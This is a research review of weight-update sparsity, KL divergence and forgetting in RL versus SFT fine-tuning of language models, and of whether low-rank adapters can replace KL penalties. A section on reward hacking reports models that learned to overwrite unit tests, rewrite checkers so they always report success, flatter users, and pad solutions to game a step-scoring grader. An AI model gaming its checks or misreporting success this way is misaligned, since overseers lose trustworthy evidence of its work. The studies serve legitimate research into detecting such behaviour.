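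In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) tested whether rounding caused the sparsity by repeating the same training in float32. The resulting models performed identically, but their updates were not sparse, so the performance did not come from leaving most weights unchanged.

Two later papers measured the effect step by step, because engineers who run training and text generation on separate machines want to send only the changed weights. *SparseRL-Sync* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that a GRPO step on a 30-billion-weight Qwen model changed 99.46% of the float32 master weights but only 0.61% of their bfloat16 copies. The same kind of update changed 2.43% of the copies in FP16, another 16-bit format with finer spacing at these sizes, and 0.07% in an 8-bit format. The share of unchanged weights therefore depends as much on the number format as on the training method.

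Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, found that about 99% of weights receive a nonzero gradient at each step, so sparse gradients don't explain the sparse updates. A change must exceed roughly 1/256 of a weight's size to show up in bfloat16. Using only the sizes of the weights, they calculated that 95% to 98% would show no change after one step at a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶, close to the 99% they observed. They also point out that reinforcement learning usually runs at lower learning rates than SFT because it becomes unstable at higher ones (above about 5 × 10⁻⁶ in their tests). Learning rates may therefore account for part of the difference that Mukherjee and colleagues saw between the two methods.

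### The three-gate account

In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) accept that rounding makes the sparsity visible but argue that something else determines where the changes occur. They first recounted the unchanged weights, because an absolute tolerance of 10⁻⁵ treats 0.000001 and 0.000002 as equal, although more than a hundred bfloat16 values lie between them. Counting a weight as unchanged only if its stored value was identical, they found that reinforcement learning left 36% to 92% of weights unchanged and SFT left 0.6% to 18.8%. The lowest figures for reinforcement learning came from unusually long training, as one would expect if small steps accumulate.

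Their explanation has three steps, which they call gates. At the first, the KL anchor, on-policy training keeps each step small. A step makes some of the model's own answers more likely and others less likely, but it doesn't pull the model toward text from elsewhere. For small steps, Zhu and colleagues prove that the KL between the new and old models is at most about the KL between the old model and the reweighted version it is being fitted to. Many algorithms also clip the update, which removes the incentive to change a token's probability by more than a set fraction in one round, and this can keep the KL small when there is no explicit penalty. With the Fisher approximation, a limit of K on the KL then becomes a limit on the length of the update:

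‖Δ‖ ≤ √(2K/μ),

where μ is the lowest curvature among the directions that the update uses. If K is 0.001, the limit is 0.45 when μ is 0.01 but 45 when μ is 0.000001. It also covers only one step. In a run that Zhu and colleagues carried out without a KL penalty, the divergence kept rising throughout training.

The second gate is the geometry of the pretrained model. A trained matrix stretches some input directions much more than others, and the ones it stretches most are its principal directions. Zhu and colleagues propose that the small steps allowed by the first gate go mostly into directions where behavior is less sensitive and barely change the principal ones. Part of this follows from a standard theorem. The sine of the angle by which the top k directions rotate is at most the update's largest singular value divided by the gap between the matrix's k-th and next singular values, so a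 small enough update can't rotate them far. The preference for less sensitive directions is a hypothesis, however. It would also weaken the first gate, because an update that uses low-curvature directions has a small μ and therefore a loose limit on its length.

Measurements of the matrices do fit the account. In the released models Zhu and colleagues examined, principal directions rotated much less after reinforcement learning than after SFT. *On the Geometry of On-Policy Distillation* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern in an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, where the angles in one representative layer rose above 10 degrees after SFT but stayed below 0.5 degrees after reinforcement learning. However, the SFT run started from the pretrained model and the reinforcement learning run started from the resulting SFT model, so the two runs did not have the same amount left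 to learn.

The evidence about individual weights is harder to interpret. Measuring curvature directly would have taken too much computation, so Zhu and colleagues used a stand-in, the "principal weights", which are the largest entries in a low-rank approximation of the matrix. Reinforcement learning changed these less often than chance would predict, and changed weights of small magnitude more often. Rounding would produce much the same pattern even if geometry had no effect, since only small weights change visibly on the first step.

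They also rotated the value and output matrices of one layer without changing the model's outputs. In another layer, they did the same and shuffled the attention heads. Two ordinary training runs from the same model tend to change many of the same positions. This overlap fell to chance in the altered layers but stayed high everywhere else. Zhu and colleagues take this as strong causal evidence for the second gate. But a rotation also changes which individual entries are small, and shuffling moves them to new positions, so rounding would move the visible changes too. The experiment shows that the positions depend on how the pretrained weights are laid out, but not whether curvature or magnitude is responsible.

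A third experiment trained only part of a model with 1.5 billion weights. Training the principal half gave an average accuracy of 53.8% on four mathematics tests after 320 steps, compared with 55.4% for the other half and 57.4% for all the weights. This somewhat supports the geometric view, though the principal half may have been at a disadvantage if its larger weights needed larger updates before their bfloat16 copies changed. The tests measured only how well the model learned mathematics, not what it forgot.

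The third gate is rounding, which hides changes too small to register in bfloat16. When Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate, most of the apparent sparsity disappeared. They call precision an amplifier and not the cause, because their software kept the optimizer's values in float32. Miahi and Belilovsky conclude more simply that rounding and low learning rates together explain the sparsity. Their calculation from magnitudes accounts for most of the unchanged weights, so geometry adds little to the explanation of how many there are. The geometric account is better supported as a description of how far principal directions rotate.

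A more recent explanation returns to the Fisher matrix. Zhang, Mukherjee and Peng (2026), in *Understanding LLM Parameter Update Sparsity through the Lens of Fisher*, use only its diagonal, which has one entry Fᵢ for each weight and measures how sensitive the model's own answers are to that weight. They prove that the expected gradient for weight i satisfies

|gᵢ| ≤ a · √Fᵢ,

where a depends on the training signal. In reinforcement learning, a is the typical spread of rewards for the same prompt. In SFT it depends on how far the example answers are from the model's own, and it can be very large. A weight with a small Fᵢ must therefore have a small expected gradient as long as a is moderate. That alone doesn't explain why a weight stays still, because Adam divides out much of the gradient's size before taking a step.

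Another result in the same paper matters more for update constraints. Zhang and colleagues ranked all the weights of a 1.7-billion-weight Qwen model by Fᵢ before training, then trained only the highest-ranked ones with reinforcement learning on mathematics. Training 0.1% of the weights gave 85% of the improvement from full training, and training 5% gave 99%. Randomly chosen sets of the same size did much worse. This seems to conflict with the idea that reinforcement learning avoids sensitive directions, although sensitivity to single weights and curvature along principal directions are different quantities. It also means that a developer can freeze 99.9% of the weights and still allow most of a large change in behavior.

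Rank has a similar weakness. The ordinary rank of an update counts every direction in which the update is not exactly zero, however slight the effect. Rounding alone can raise it, because rounding changes each entry separately and so breaks the exact linear relationships among rows and columns that low rank requires. Shen and colleagues instead used the stable rank, which is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. An update with one singular value of 1 and 4,095 of 0.001 has a rank of 4,096 but a stable rank of 1.004.

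By this measure, updates from reinforcement learning became more concentrated during training, while those from SFT became less concentrated. Shen and colleagues focused mainly on on-policy distillation, in which a model generates its own answers and a stronger model grades every token. Performance held up when they restricted its updates to 16 directions per matrix, but the same restriction damaged SFT. The updates that Mukherjee and colleagues found to be nearly full rank could therefore still get most of their effect from a few directions.

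### Output divergence as a predictor

Shenfeld and colleagues first confirmed that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than SFT. They trained a Qwen model with 3 billion weights on mathematics, science questions or the use of software tools, with either SFT or GRPO, and without a KL penalty. They ran each method dozens of times with different settings to compare the best trade-offs each could reach between learning the new task and forgetting. They measured forgetting with six standard benchmarks of common sense, factual knowledge, instruction following and programming. As accuracy on the new task rose, the GRPO models' scores on these benchmarks stayed nearly flat, while the SFT models' scores fell, most steeply after training on mathematics. A robot-control model showed the same difference.

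Searching for a predictor requires many more runs than are practical with a language model, so Shenfeld and colleagues used a small three-layer network instead. They first trained it on two tasks, with 500 images for each. One task was to identify items of clothing, and the other was to look at a handwritten digit and give any digit of the same parity, so 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 were all correct for a picture of a 4. They then fine-tuned the network on the digits alone and measured how much accuracy it lost on clothing. They repeated this with several training methods and 15 learning rates, and included checkpoints from the middle of training, which gave about 500 results per method.

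For each candidate predictor, they fitted a quadratic curve to forgetting and calculated R², the share of the variation that the curve accounts for:

| What changed during fine-tuning | R² with forgetting |
|---|---|
| Outputs on the new task, forward KL | 0.96 |
| Outputs on the new task, reverse KL | 0.93 |
| Outputs on the new task, total variation | 0.80 |
| Outputs on the new task, L2 distance | 0.56 |
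| Weights, sum of absolute changes | 0.34 |
| Weights, L2 distance weighted by Fisher information | 0.58 |
| Weights, largest singular value of the update | 0.58 |
| Internal activations, L1 distance | 0.52 |
| Internal activations, L2 distance | 0.55 |

Sparsity and rank have no entry because they didn't vary. In float32, every method changed all the weights, and every update had full rank. Some runs moved the weights far but caused little forgetting, and others did the reverse.

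The Fisher-weighted distance predicted forgetting poorly, even though Shenfeld and colleagues computed it on inputs from the old task, where it should approximate the KL on that task for small updates. This is probably because many of the updates were too large for the approximation to hold, or because the calculation simplified the Fisher matrix.

The forward KL's success as a predictor is notable because measuring it requires only data from the new task, which a developer always has. But the substitute network may make it look more predictive than it is. Both tasks share the same ten output units, so training that pushes every even digit toward the label 0 also affects the unit for one of the clothing categories. In the language model experiments, where the link between tasks is less direct, R² fell to 0.71. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the drop to noise in their estimates of KL and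 accuracy.

They also tested the prediction by changing the SFT labels. Suppose that the network, shown a picture of an even digit, gives 0 a probability of 0.10, 2 a probability of 0.40, 4 a probability of 0.20, 6 and 8 a probability of 0.05 each, and the odd digits 0.20 altogether. SFT that labels every even digit 0 moves all the probability to an answer the network rarely chose, and the reverse KL is 2.30. The labels could instead drop the odd digits and rescale the rest to 0.125, 0.50, 0.25, 0.0625 and 0.0625. These labels are also always correct, but the reverse KL is only 0.22.

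Shenfeld and colleagues calculated such labels for every image and called them the oracle distribution. SFT on the oracle labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. SFT on answers generated by a model already trained with reinforcement learning matched that model's trade-off. Both results suggest that forgetting depends more on which answers the model ends up giving than on the algorithm used to train it.

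On the science task, they then compared four algorithms to see which feature of reinforcement learning keeps the KL low. GRPO and a variant of it that learns only from correct answers train on the model's own current output. SFT and SimPO train on fixed data, and SimPO, like GRPO, also learns from incorrect answers. The two on-policy methods stayed closer to the reference and forgot less, while learning from incorrect answers made little difference.

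### The theorem behind RL's Razor

Shenfeld and colleagues also offer a proof that policy-gradient training, the family to which GRPO belongs, finds the nearest solution in KL. Let p be the model's current probabilities over a finite set of answers and S the set of correct ones. Sampling from p and throwing away the wrong answers leaves the distribution p(· | S), which rescales the probabilities of the correct answers so that they sum to 1. For any distribution q that gives only correct answers,

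KL(q ‖ p) = KL(q ‖ p(· | S)) − log p(S).

The last term doesn't depend on q, and the one before it is zero only when q equals p(· | S). Throwing away wrong answers therefore yields the always-correct distribution with the lowest reverse KL from the current model. The proof treats training as a loop that computes this distribution, fits the model to it and repeats. Under certain conditions, the loop converges to the always-correct policy nearest to the starting model, among those the model can represent.

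The conditions are demanding. The reward must be either 0 or 1, and the model must choose once from a finite set of answers. The policies it can represent must form an exponential family, in which log-probabilities are linear in the adjustable parameters apart from a normalizing term. Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that neural networks generally don't meet this condition. The family must also contain an always-correct policy, and every policy in it must give every answer a nonzero probability. These two requirements can't both hold exactly if any answer is wrong, so the result makes sense only as a statement about a limit. Finally, each fit must be exact, or the errors over the whole run must have a finite sum.

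Ordinary gradient steps can violate that last condition even in the simplest exponential family. Suppose a softmax policy has a separate adjustable score for each of three answers, two correct ones with starting probabilities of 0.4 and 0.2 and a wrong one with 0.4. The nearest always-correct policy keeps the correct answers in their two-to-one ratio, at a reverse KL of 0.51. The gradient of the expected reward with respect to a score is the answer's probability times the difference between its reward and the average reward. This is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 for the first answer and 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 for the second, and the first answer's score continues to rise faster at every step. With small steps, the first answer ends up with nearly all the probability, at a reverse KL of 0.92. In this example, policy gradients therefore lead to a solution closer to the starting policy than SFT on the second answer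 alone, which would bring the KL to 1.61, but not to the nearest one.

### A weaker correlation in Retaining by Doing

*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2026), from a group at Princeton, reached similar conclusions about reinforcement learning at about the same time, but found a weaker link between KL and forgetting. The group trained Qwen models and Meta's open Llama models on instruction following, general knowledge or an arithmetic puzzle called Countdown, then tested each model on the other tasks. In the 8-billion-weight Llama model, SFT on answers from a larger model lowered scores on those other tasks by an average of 27.8 to 38.5 percentage points, depending on the training task, while GRPO lowered them by at most 3.4. Removing GRPO's KL penalty made little difference, except for Llama models trained on instruction following, so in most cases the explicit penalty was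 not what protected the models.

Training on a model's own answers helped only if the answers were reasonably fresh. When Chen and colleagues generated the answers once, from the initial model, SFT still caused severe forgetting. When they generated new ones at the start of each pass through the data, it caused little or none. Mukherjee and colleagues found that SFT on a model's own correct answers left more than 90% of the weights unchanged, so a model may forget severely even when its update is sparse. The two teams used different models and settings, though, and neither measured both sparsity and forgetting.

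Chen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.52 between forward KL and forgetting across all models, methods and datasets. Squaring it gives an R² of 0.27, the share of variation that a straight line would account for. This is still not directly comparable with the R² of 0.71 from Shenfeld and colleagues, because they fitted a curve and Chen and colleagues pooled tasks on which KL has very different scales.

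In the Llama model with 1 billion weights, GRPO on Countdown reached a KL of 70.6 with no loss on the other tasks, while SFT on instruction following reached 61.1 and lost 26.2 points. Evidently, a similar KL can come with very different amounts of forgetting on different tasks. Even within a task, a lower KL sometimes came with more forgetting. On general knowledge, SFT on the model's own answers had a KL of 39.3 and lost 34.6 points, while SFT on the larger model's answers had a KL of 48.4 and lost 28.9. Chen and colleagues estimated each KL from only 100 examples, which adds some noise. In all six comparisons they list, GRPO had both the lowest KL and the least forgetting. KL separated on-policy training from SFT well but was less reliable for ranking SFT runs against each other.

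### Consequences for limits on weights

None of the weight measures in Shenfeld and colleagues' table had an R² above 0.58, so a developer who knows only how far the weights moved can't say with much confidence how much the model forgot. This applies mainly to comparisons between training methods, since the study included both SFT and reinforcement learning runs, none with an update constraint. Within a single method, though, tightening any limit on the update's size far enough returns the reference model, which brings forgetting to zero. The measurements don't show how quickly forgetting falls as the limit tightens, or how much of the new task the model still learns.

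The measurements also don't cover low-rank adapters, because every update in the study had full rank. Testing whether a cap on rank reduces forgetting would require experiments that train adapters and full models side by side. A developer using any of these constraints can still measure the forward KL on the new task during training, though this requires running the reference model as well. Forward KL is a better guide to lost abilities than the number of frozen weights.

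A curve fitted to lost abilities may be a poor guide to lost refusals. None of the benchmarks that Shenfeld and colleagues used for language models tests whether a model declines harmful requests. Chen and colleagues included two safety datasets, but their main results average the safety scores with scores for mathematics and general knowledge. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, benign fine-tuning removed most refusals but only slightly reduced accuracy on science questions, so such a curve would have predicted much less damage to refusal than occurred.

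## Experiments replacing the KL penalty with low-rank adapters

Several teams have tested whether a low-rank adapter can replace the explicit KL penalty by training adapters with reinforcement learning without the penalty. These models usually did about as well on the task as models trained with it. It is less clear whether low rank was the reason, or whether the models stayed close to their reference models in a way that matters for safety.

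### An early result with PPO

In *Exploring the impact of low-rank adaptation on the performance, efficiency, and regularization*, Sun, Gupta and Iyyer (2023) trained LLaMA 7B, an early open model from Meta, to follow instructions. They used proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm on which GRPO builds. Their rank-8 adapters changed only the attention matrices, which cut the number of A100 GPUs they needed from eight to two.

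Language models judged each model's responses against those of OpenAI's text-davinci-003 on 805 instructions. The LoRA models trained with a KL penalty won 47.5% of the comparisons, and those trained without one won 48.2%. The model they started from won 37.0%, and a public model that other researchers had trained with full fine-tuning and a KL penalty won 46.7%.

Removing the penalty didn't lower the score, but it let the model drift further from the reference model. The KL divergence rose throughout training in every configuration, and by step 180 it was about six times as high without the penalty as with the standard one. In one configuration, Sun and colleagues reversed the penalty so that training rewarded divergence. With the same small adapters, the model then moved so far from the reference that the reward leveled off or fell. Win rates were highest at a divergence of about 0.05 to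 0.12 per token and dropped at much higher values, so a rank of 8 did not by itself prevent overtraining.

They also measured factual accuracy, the closest these experiments come to a test of honesty. Each model wrote biographies of 183 people, and an automatic checker calculated the share of claims that were correct. That share was 39.7% before reinforcement learning, 34.5% for the public model with full fine-tuning, 39.4% for LoRA with the penalty and 38.4% for LoRA without it. This favors LoRA, but the public model came from a separate training run of a different length. It also wrote longer biographies, averaging 248 tokens compared with 218 for LoRA without the penalty.

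Sun and colleagues suggested that LoRA acts as a regularizer because it leaves most of the weights unchanged, including all the MLPs. To test this, they would have needed to run full fine-tuning without the penalty as well, but they didn't have the hardware.

### Rottman and colleagues' GRPO experiments

Rottman and colleagues ran the missing comparison three years later, in the same paper as their theoretical bound on KL. They trained three instruction-tuned models, Gemma-3-1B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-3B, on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. Each run lasted 300 GRPO steps, with a batch size of 32 and a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶. The adapters covered all the linear layers and had ranks of 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 or 128. The researchers trained each combination of model and rank once with a KL penalty coefficient of 0.05 and once without the penalty, for 36 runs in total, with a single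 random seed.

The KL divergence rose with rank in all three models. Adapters of rank 16 or lower stayed close to the reference model, while those of rank 64 or higher had about ten times the divergence. Accuracy hardly depended on the penalty. The table gives averages over the six ranks, first without the penalty and then with it. MATH-500 contains harder math problems, and GPQA contains graduate-level science questions.

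| Model | GSM8K (%) | MATH-500 (%) | GPQA (%) | Minutes per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 76.9 / 76.9 | 65.7 / 65.8 | 32.6 / 30.4 | 115 / 123 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 49.9 / 48.4 | 32.1 / 32.2 | 26.7 / 27.4 | 335 / 354 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 68.6 / 68.4 | 43.1 / 43.2 | 29.0 / 28.2 | 162 / 182 |

Leaving out the KL penalty saved 5% to 11% of the training time. Rottman and colleagues report a saving of 7% to 20%, but those figures match the minutes saved, not the percentages. The GPQA scores are multiples of 1/198, which implies a test of 198 questions. With that many questions, a single score near 30% has a standard error of about 3 points, so the differences on that test mean little.

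The tables omit the scores of the untrained models, which makes it hard to tell how much each run learned. Gemma may have learned less at lower ranks. Without the penalty, its GSM8K accuracy rose steadily with rank, from 48.2% at rank 4 to 52.3% at rank 128. With the penalty, accuracy showed no such trend and was 46.4% at rank 128. Some of the low divergence at low ranks could therefore come from the model learning less, rather than learning the same amount with fewer side effects.

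The most important experiment compared a rank-16 adapter with full fine-tuning on Gemma, each with and without the KL penalty. Throughout training, the KL divergence was about ten times lower with the adapter than with full fine-tuning, whether or not the penalty was used. Adding the penalty lowered the divergence only modestly in either case. The reward, which combined correct answers with correct formatting, fell to zero by the end of full fine-tuning without the penalty, compared with 3.0 with it. With the adapter, the reward ended just below 4.0 either way.

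Rottman and colleagues conclude that the low-rank constraint can provide enough regularization by itself, at least in short runs on small models. They call the evidence preliminary. The collapse under full fine-tuning happened in one run with one seed. Developers usually add a KL penalty to prevent the reward from rising while the quality of the answers falls. In this run, the reward collapsed instead, which is more typical of unstable training.

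The form of the penalty may also have mattered. Rottman and colleagues used the default in TRL, a widely used training library. For a sampled token to which the reference gives q times the probability that the current model does, this penalty is

q − 1 − log q.

The penalty formula averages to the reverse KL over the current model's samples, but differentiating it for a fixed set of samples and then averaging gives the gradient of the forward KL. Rottman and colleagues acknowledge that this mismatch can make training unstable. Sun and colleagues had subtracted the same formula from the reward, rather than adding it to the loss, and found that it slowed the growth of KL less than the standard penalty did. The four-way test therefore compares LoRA with one common penalty at one strength, and a different penalty might have done better.

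### The shared learning rate

Rottman and colleagues give one learning rate for all their experiments and no separate one for full fine-tuning. This is a serious problem for the comparison between LoRA and full fine-tuning. In *LoRA Without Regret*, Thinking Machines found that the best learning rate for LoRA is about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning, in both SFT and reinforcement learning. A fit to SFT runs on 14 Llama and Qwen models put the ratio at 9.8. In its guide to LoRA, the company warns that people often keep their old learning rate by mistake when they switch from full fine-tuning.

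Part of the reason is that B starts at zero, so the adapter learns slowly at first and speeds up as B grows. Thinking Machines suggests a ratio of about 15 for runs shorter than roughly 100 steps. The company cannot fully explain the ratio. A simple derivation predicts a ratio equal to the model's width divided by 2α, which is 32 for a width of 2,048 and α = 32, but in the experiments the ratio stayed near 10 regardless of width.

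At a shared learning rate, an adapter should therefore move less than a fully fine-tuned model even if low rank had no special effect on stability. For small updates, KL grows with the square of the update's length, so a tenfold gap in KL requires only about a 3.2-fold gap in length. If length is proportional to the learning rate, a tenfold difference in rate could produce a hundredfold difference in KL. That is more than enough to explain the gap in the Gemma experiment, although the small-update formula is unreliable for a model that has collapsed.

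The learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶ also seems to favor LoRA. It is low for an adapter, but Miahi and Belilovsky found that reinforcement learning became unstable above roughly this rate. In a Stanford student report, *Does LoRA Rank Requirement Scale with Reward Density?*, Gernitis tried several rates for a small Qwen model and settled on 3 × 10⁻⁵ for LoRA and 1 × 10⁻⁵ for full fine-tuning. Those numbers come from other models and batch sizes, so they don't prove that the learning rate caused Gemma's collapse, but they make it a plausible cause that the experiment can't rule out.

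The adapter ended with a higher reward than full fine-tuning with the penalty, at a much lower KL, which doesn't fit the idea that it only learned more slowly. But the result is also consistent with a badly chosen learning rate for full fine-tuning, because a rate that is too high can move the model far from the reference without much learning.

Thinking Machines came closer to a fair comparison by searching for the best learning rate in each setting. Its reinforcement learning objective had no KL term. On GSM8K and a larger set of math problems called MATH, full fine-tuning of Llama-3.1-8B reached the same peak accuracy as LoRA, so full fine-tuning did not need a penalty to train successfully. LoRA worked well over a wider range of learning rates, which is useful to developers and may be why the adapter didn't fail in the Gemma experiment. But the article doesn't report how far either kind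 of model moved from its reference, so it doesn't show whether LoRA gives a lower KL at the same accuracy.

In another experiment without a KL penalty, high-rank adapters collapsed but full fine-tuning did not. *Structure Over Scale* reports GRPO runs on Qwen3-8B with a set of difficult math problems and a learning rate of 10⁻⁵. LoRA scored 79.3% at ranks 1 and 4 and 73.1% at rank 64, but only 4.7% at rank 128 and 2.3% at rank 256. Full fine-tuning scored 77.3%, or an average of 73.2% over three seeds. If capping the rank kept training stable, full fine-tuning should have been less stable than rank 128. These runs were harder than Rottman and colleagues' runs because they started from a model without instruction tuning, which had to learn the answer format as well as the mathematics.

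Even there, the failures depended on other settings. With a constant learning rate, every method collapsed immediately, but warming the rate up gradually and then decaying it let full fine-tuning and the lower-rank adapters learn. With batches of 128 sampled answers instead of 64, accuracy at rank 64 fell to 8.7%, and a second seed gave nearly the same result. The number of directions the update used doesn't explain the collapses either. By a measure that gives less weight to minor directions, the failed rank-128 adapter used about 10 and the working rank-64 adapter about 14.

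The increase in KL with rank has a similar problem. Chen and colleagues studied learning rates across LoRA ranks and identify one case in which the best rate is roughly the same at every rank and another in which it is inversely proportional to rank. In the second case, a learning rate suited to rank 4 would be 32 times too high at rank 128. Which case applies depends partly on the scaling factor, which Rottman and colleagues don't state.

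A better test would tune the learning rate for each rank and for full fine-tuning, repeat the runs with several seeds and compare KL at equal reward. To assess safety, it would also have to measure behavior such as honesty and refusal of harmful requests. Rottman and colleagues tested only whether models answered math and science questions correctly. Given Guo and colleagues' results, stable scores on such questions are weak evidence that a model still refuses harmful requests.

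### How much a low-rank adapter can learn

In reinforcement learning, low-rank adapters often learn as much as full fine-tuning. Thinking Machines found that even rank 1 matched full fine-tuning on math problems, given a suitable learning rate. This matters because a low KL would be unsurprising and of little use if the adapters always learned less.

The company attributes this to how little information reinforcement learning provides. If the reward only indicates whether an answer is right, each answer provides at most one bit, however long it is. Training on 10,000 problems with 32 answers each then provides at most 320,000 bits. A rank-1 adapter for Llama-3.1-8B has about 3 million trainable weights, more than enough to store that information. SFT provides roughly one bit per token, and in the company's SFT experiments low-rank adapters fell behind once the dataset became too large for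 them.

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, went much further. Their method, TinyLoRA, first finds the directions that each weight matrix W stretches most, using the singular value decomposition W ≈ UΣVᵀ. It freezes these and trains only a short list of numbers v₁, …, vᵤ, which set how the directions are recombined:

ΔW = UΣ (v₁P₁ + … + vᵤPᵤ) Vᵀ.

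The P matrices are random and fixed. In the main experiments, U and V contain two directions each, so each matrix's update has rank at most 2. Layers can share trained numbers, so a whole model can have as few as one.

GRPO raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K from 76% to 91% by training just 13 parameters (26 bytes), and to 95% with 120 parameters. These runs had no KL penalty, and Morris and colleagues chose the best of seven learning rates for each update size, averaging over three seeds. SFT reached only 83% with 13 parameters and 84% with 120.

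The gain on GSM8K depends partly on how one measures the untrained model. In a second set of experiments, Morris and colleagues used an 88.2% baseline from earlier work for the same model, which leaves much less room for improvement. But that set also included harder tests, and training 196 parameters gave an average of 87% of the improvement from full fine-tuning across six math benchmarks.

*Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025) reports a similar result for a different constraint. Training only added a vector to each layer's output and left every weight matrix unchanged. These vectors made up about 0.0016% of the model's parameters, yet the model matched one trained with full reinforcement learning.

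Morris and colleagues suggest that this works because the model already has the necessary knowledge and only its style has to change, for example by writing longer solutions. Their smallest updates worked better in larger models, and Qwen models needed about a tenth as many trained parameters as Llama models to reach the same performance. Qwen's pretraining data may have included similar problems. The experiments covered only mathematics, so they don't show that every behavior is equally easy to change.

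If the explanation is right, capping an adapter's size would do little to stop a model from using abilities it already has, which can include ones that safety training taught it not to use.

### Reward hacking with adapters

Developers often add a KL penalty in reinforcement learning to discourage reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward without doing what the developer intended. An adapter that replaced the penalty would also have to discourage reward hacking. Rottman and colleagues' experiments couldn't test this well because they used math problems with automatically checked answers, which offer few opportunities for reward hacking.

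*Steering RL Training* (2025) trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO for 200 steps, using a rank-32 adapter, on programming problems where the model could overwrite the tests that checked its code. The model learned to exploit this loophole without being shown how or asked to. A later version of the work, *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions*, adds a medical conversation task whose reward partly favors telling users what they want to hear, and the model learned to exploit that as well.

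*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) built a similar test around an arithmetic puzzle. The model can edit two files, one with the puzzle and one with the code that checks the solution. Training rewards any submission that passes the check, but the researchers separately record whether the model solved the original puzzle. They used rank-128 adapters for models with 7 or 8 billion weights and full fine-tuning for smaller ones.

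Most models did not learn to cheat when they went straight into reinforcement learning. The results changed after SFT on about 15,600 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini, of which 1.2% happened to contain cheating. Qwen2.5-7B almost never cheated after SFT alone, but reinforcement learning then raised its cheating rate to 96%, usually by rewriting the checker so that it always reported success. Llama-3.1-8B hardly cheated after the same training with an adapter. When Khalifa and colleagues removed the cheating examples before SFT and repeated the same reinforcement learning on Qwen2.5-7B with the same adapter, cheating stayed near zero, so the difference came from the training data.

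This shows that an adapter of rank 128 can learn to cheat on nearly every problem. It doesn't show whether full fine-tuning would have been worse, because the fully fine-tuned models were also smaller. A rank of 128 is fairly high, but the rank-32 adapter on Qwen3-4B also learned to cheat.

Gernitis directly compares low-rank adapters with full fine-tuning, though on a small scale. The study trained Qwen3-1.7B on math problems with adapters of ranks 1, 4, 16, 64 and 256 and with full fine-tuning, using three seeds each and a KL penalty of 0.05. In one version of the task, a second model scored every step of a solution for plausibility without checking the final answer. In all 18 of these runs, the model learned to write more and more steps until it reached the length limit without answering, and accuracy fell from a peak of about 48% to zero. When the reward depended only on the final answer,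 training was stable at every rank.

A student project with 100 test problems can't establish much by itself, and splitting solutions at every line break made its reward unusually easy to exploit. But in that setting, changing the reward stopped the model from exploiting it, while neither limiting the adapter to rank 1 nor adding an explicit penalty did.

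## Experiments comparing what adapters and full fine-tuning forget

The best-known evidence that LoRA preserves earlier abilities comes from SFT, not reinforcement learning. In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024), Biderman, Portes and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on programming or mathematics. Some runs continued pretraining on up to 20 billion tokens, and others used instruction tuning, which is SFT on questions and answers. They compared full fine-tuning with adapters of ranks 16, 64 and 256 on all the attention and MLP matrices, choosing each method's learning rate from a sweep. They measured learning on HumanEval, a set of 164 Python problems, for programming and on GSM8K for mathematics. They measured forgetting by average accuracy on three multiple-choice tests of common sense and school science.

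After instruction tuning on code, the average on those three tests was 0.509 with a rank-64 adapter and 0.414 with full fine-tuning. But the rank-64 adapter had also learned less, scoring 0.417 on HumanEval after four passes through the data, while full fine-tuning peaked at 0.497. Biderman and colleagues call it trivial that a model forgets less when it changes less. Their rank-256 adapter is better evidence for LoRA, because it reached 0.498 on HumanEval and still forgot less than full fine-tuning.

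The mathematics results were less favorable to adapters. After 16 passes of instruction tuning, the retained score was 0.567 with a rank-256 adapter and 0.559 with full fine-tuning, but full fine-tuning had a slightly better trade-off overall. In continued pretraining on mathematics, the two methods retained almost the same score (0.616 and 0.613), but full fine-tuning reached 0.293 on GSM8K, while the best adapter reached only 0.203.

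On the code data, Biderman and colleagues also tried full fine-tuning with two standard regularizers, and neither reduced forgetting. One was weight decay, which pulls weights toward zero rather than toward their reference values. The other was dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the attention during training.

### A fairer baseline for full fine-tuning

Biderman and colleagues used the learning rate that gave each method its best score on the new task. Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, reproduced their result when choosing learning rates the same way, then compared all the learning rates and training lengths they had tried. For any LoRA checkpoint, there was a full fine-tuning checkpoint that had learned at least as much and forgotten less. Lowering the learning rate makes full fine-tuning both learn and forget less, so a difference measured at one learning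 rate per method can come from training strength rather than from the method. Higher LoRA ranks also gave better trade-offs, the opposite of what we would expect if low rank protected against forgetting.

This doesn't overturn the result on code. Liu and colleagues' only comparison on Llama-2-7B used mathematics, where Biderman and colleagues had also found full fine-tuning preferable. Liu's code experiments used GPT-2 small, a much weaker model. Full fine-tuning's advantage also depended on using the same kind of optimizer as in pretraining, which was AdamW for Llama-2. In GPT-2, plain stochastic gradient descent caused much more forgetting for the same amount of learning.

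Two smaller comparisons reached different results. In *Collaborative Parameter Learning* (2026), a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights learned 168 new answers on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, with either method. It forgot 188 earlier answers with full fine-tuning and 176 with a rank-16 adapter. On medical questions, the model forgot slightly more with the adapter. *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports much less forgetting with LoRA when BERT, an older and smaller language model, learned several tasks in sequence. Accuracy on earlier tasks fell by an average of 19.9 points with full fine-tuning and 0.6 points with LoRA. But average final accuracy was higher with full fine-tuning, at 64.5% compared with 59.5% for LoRA.

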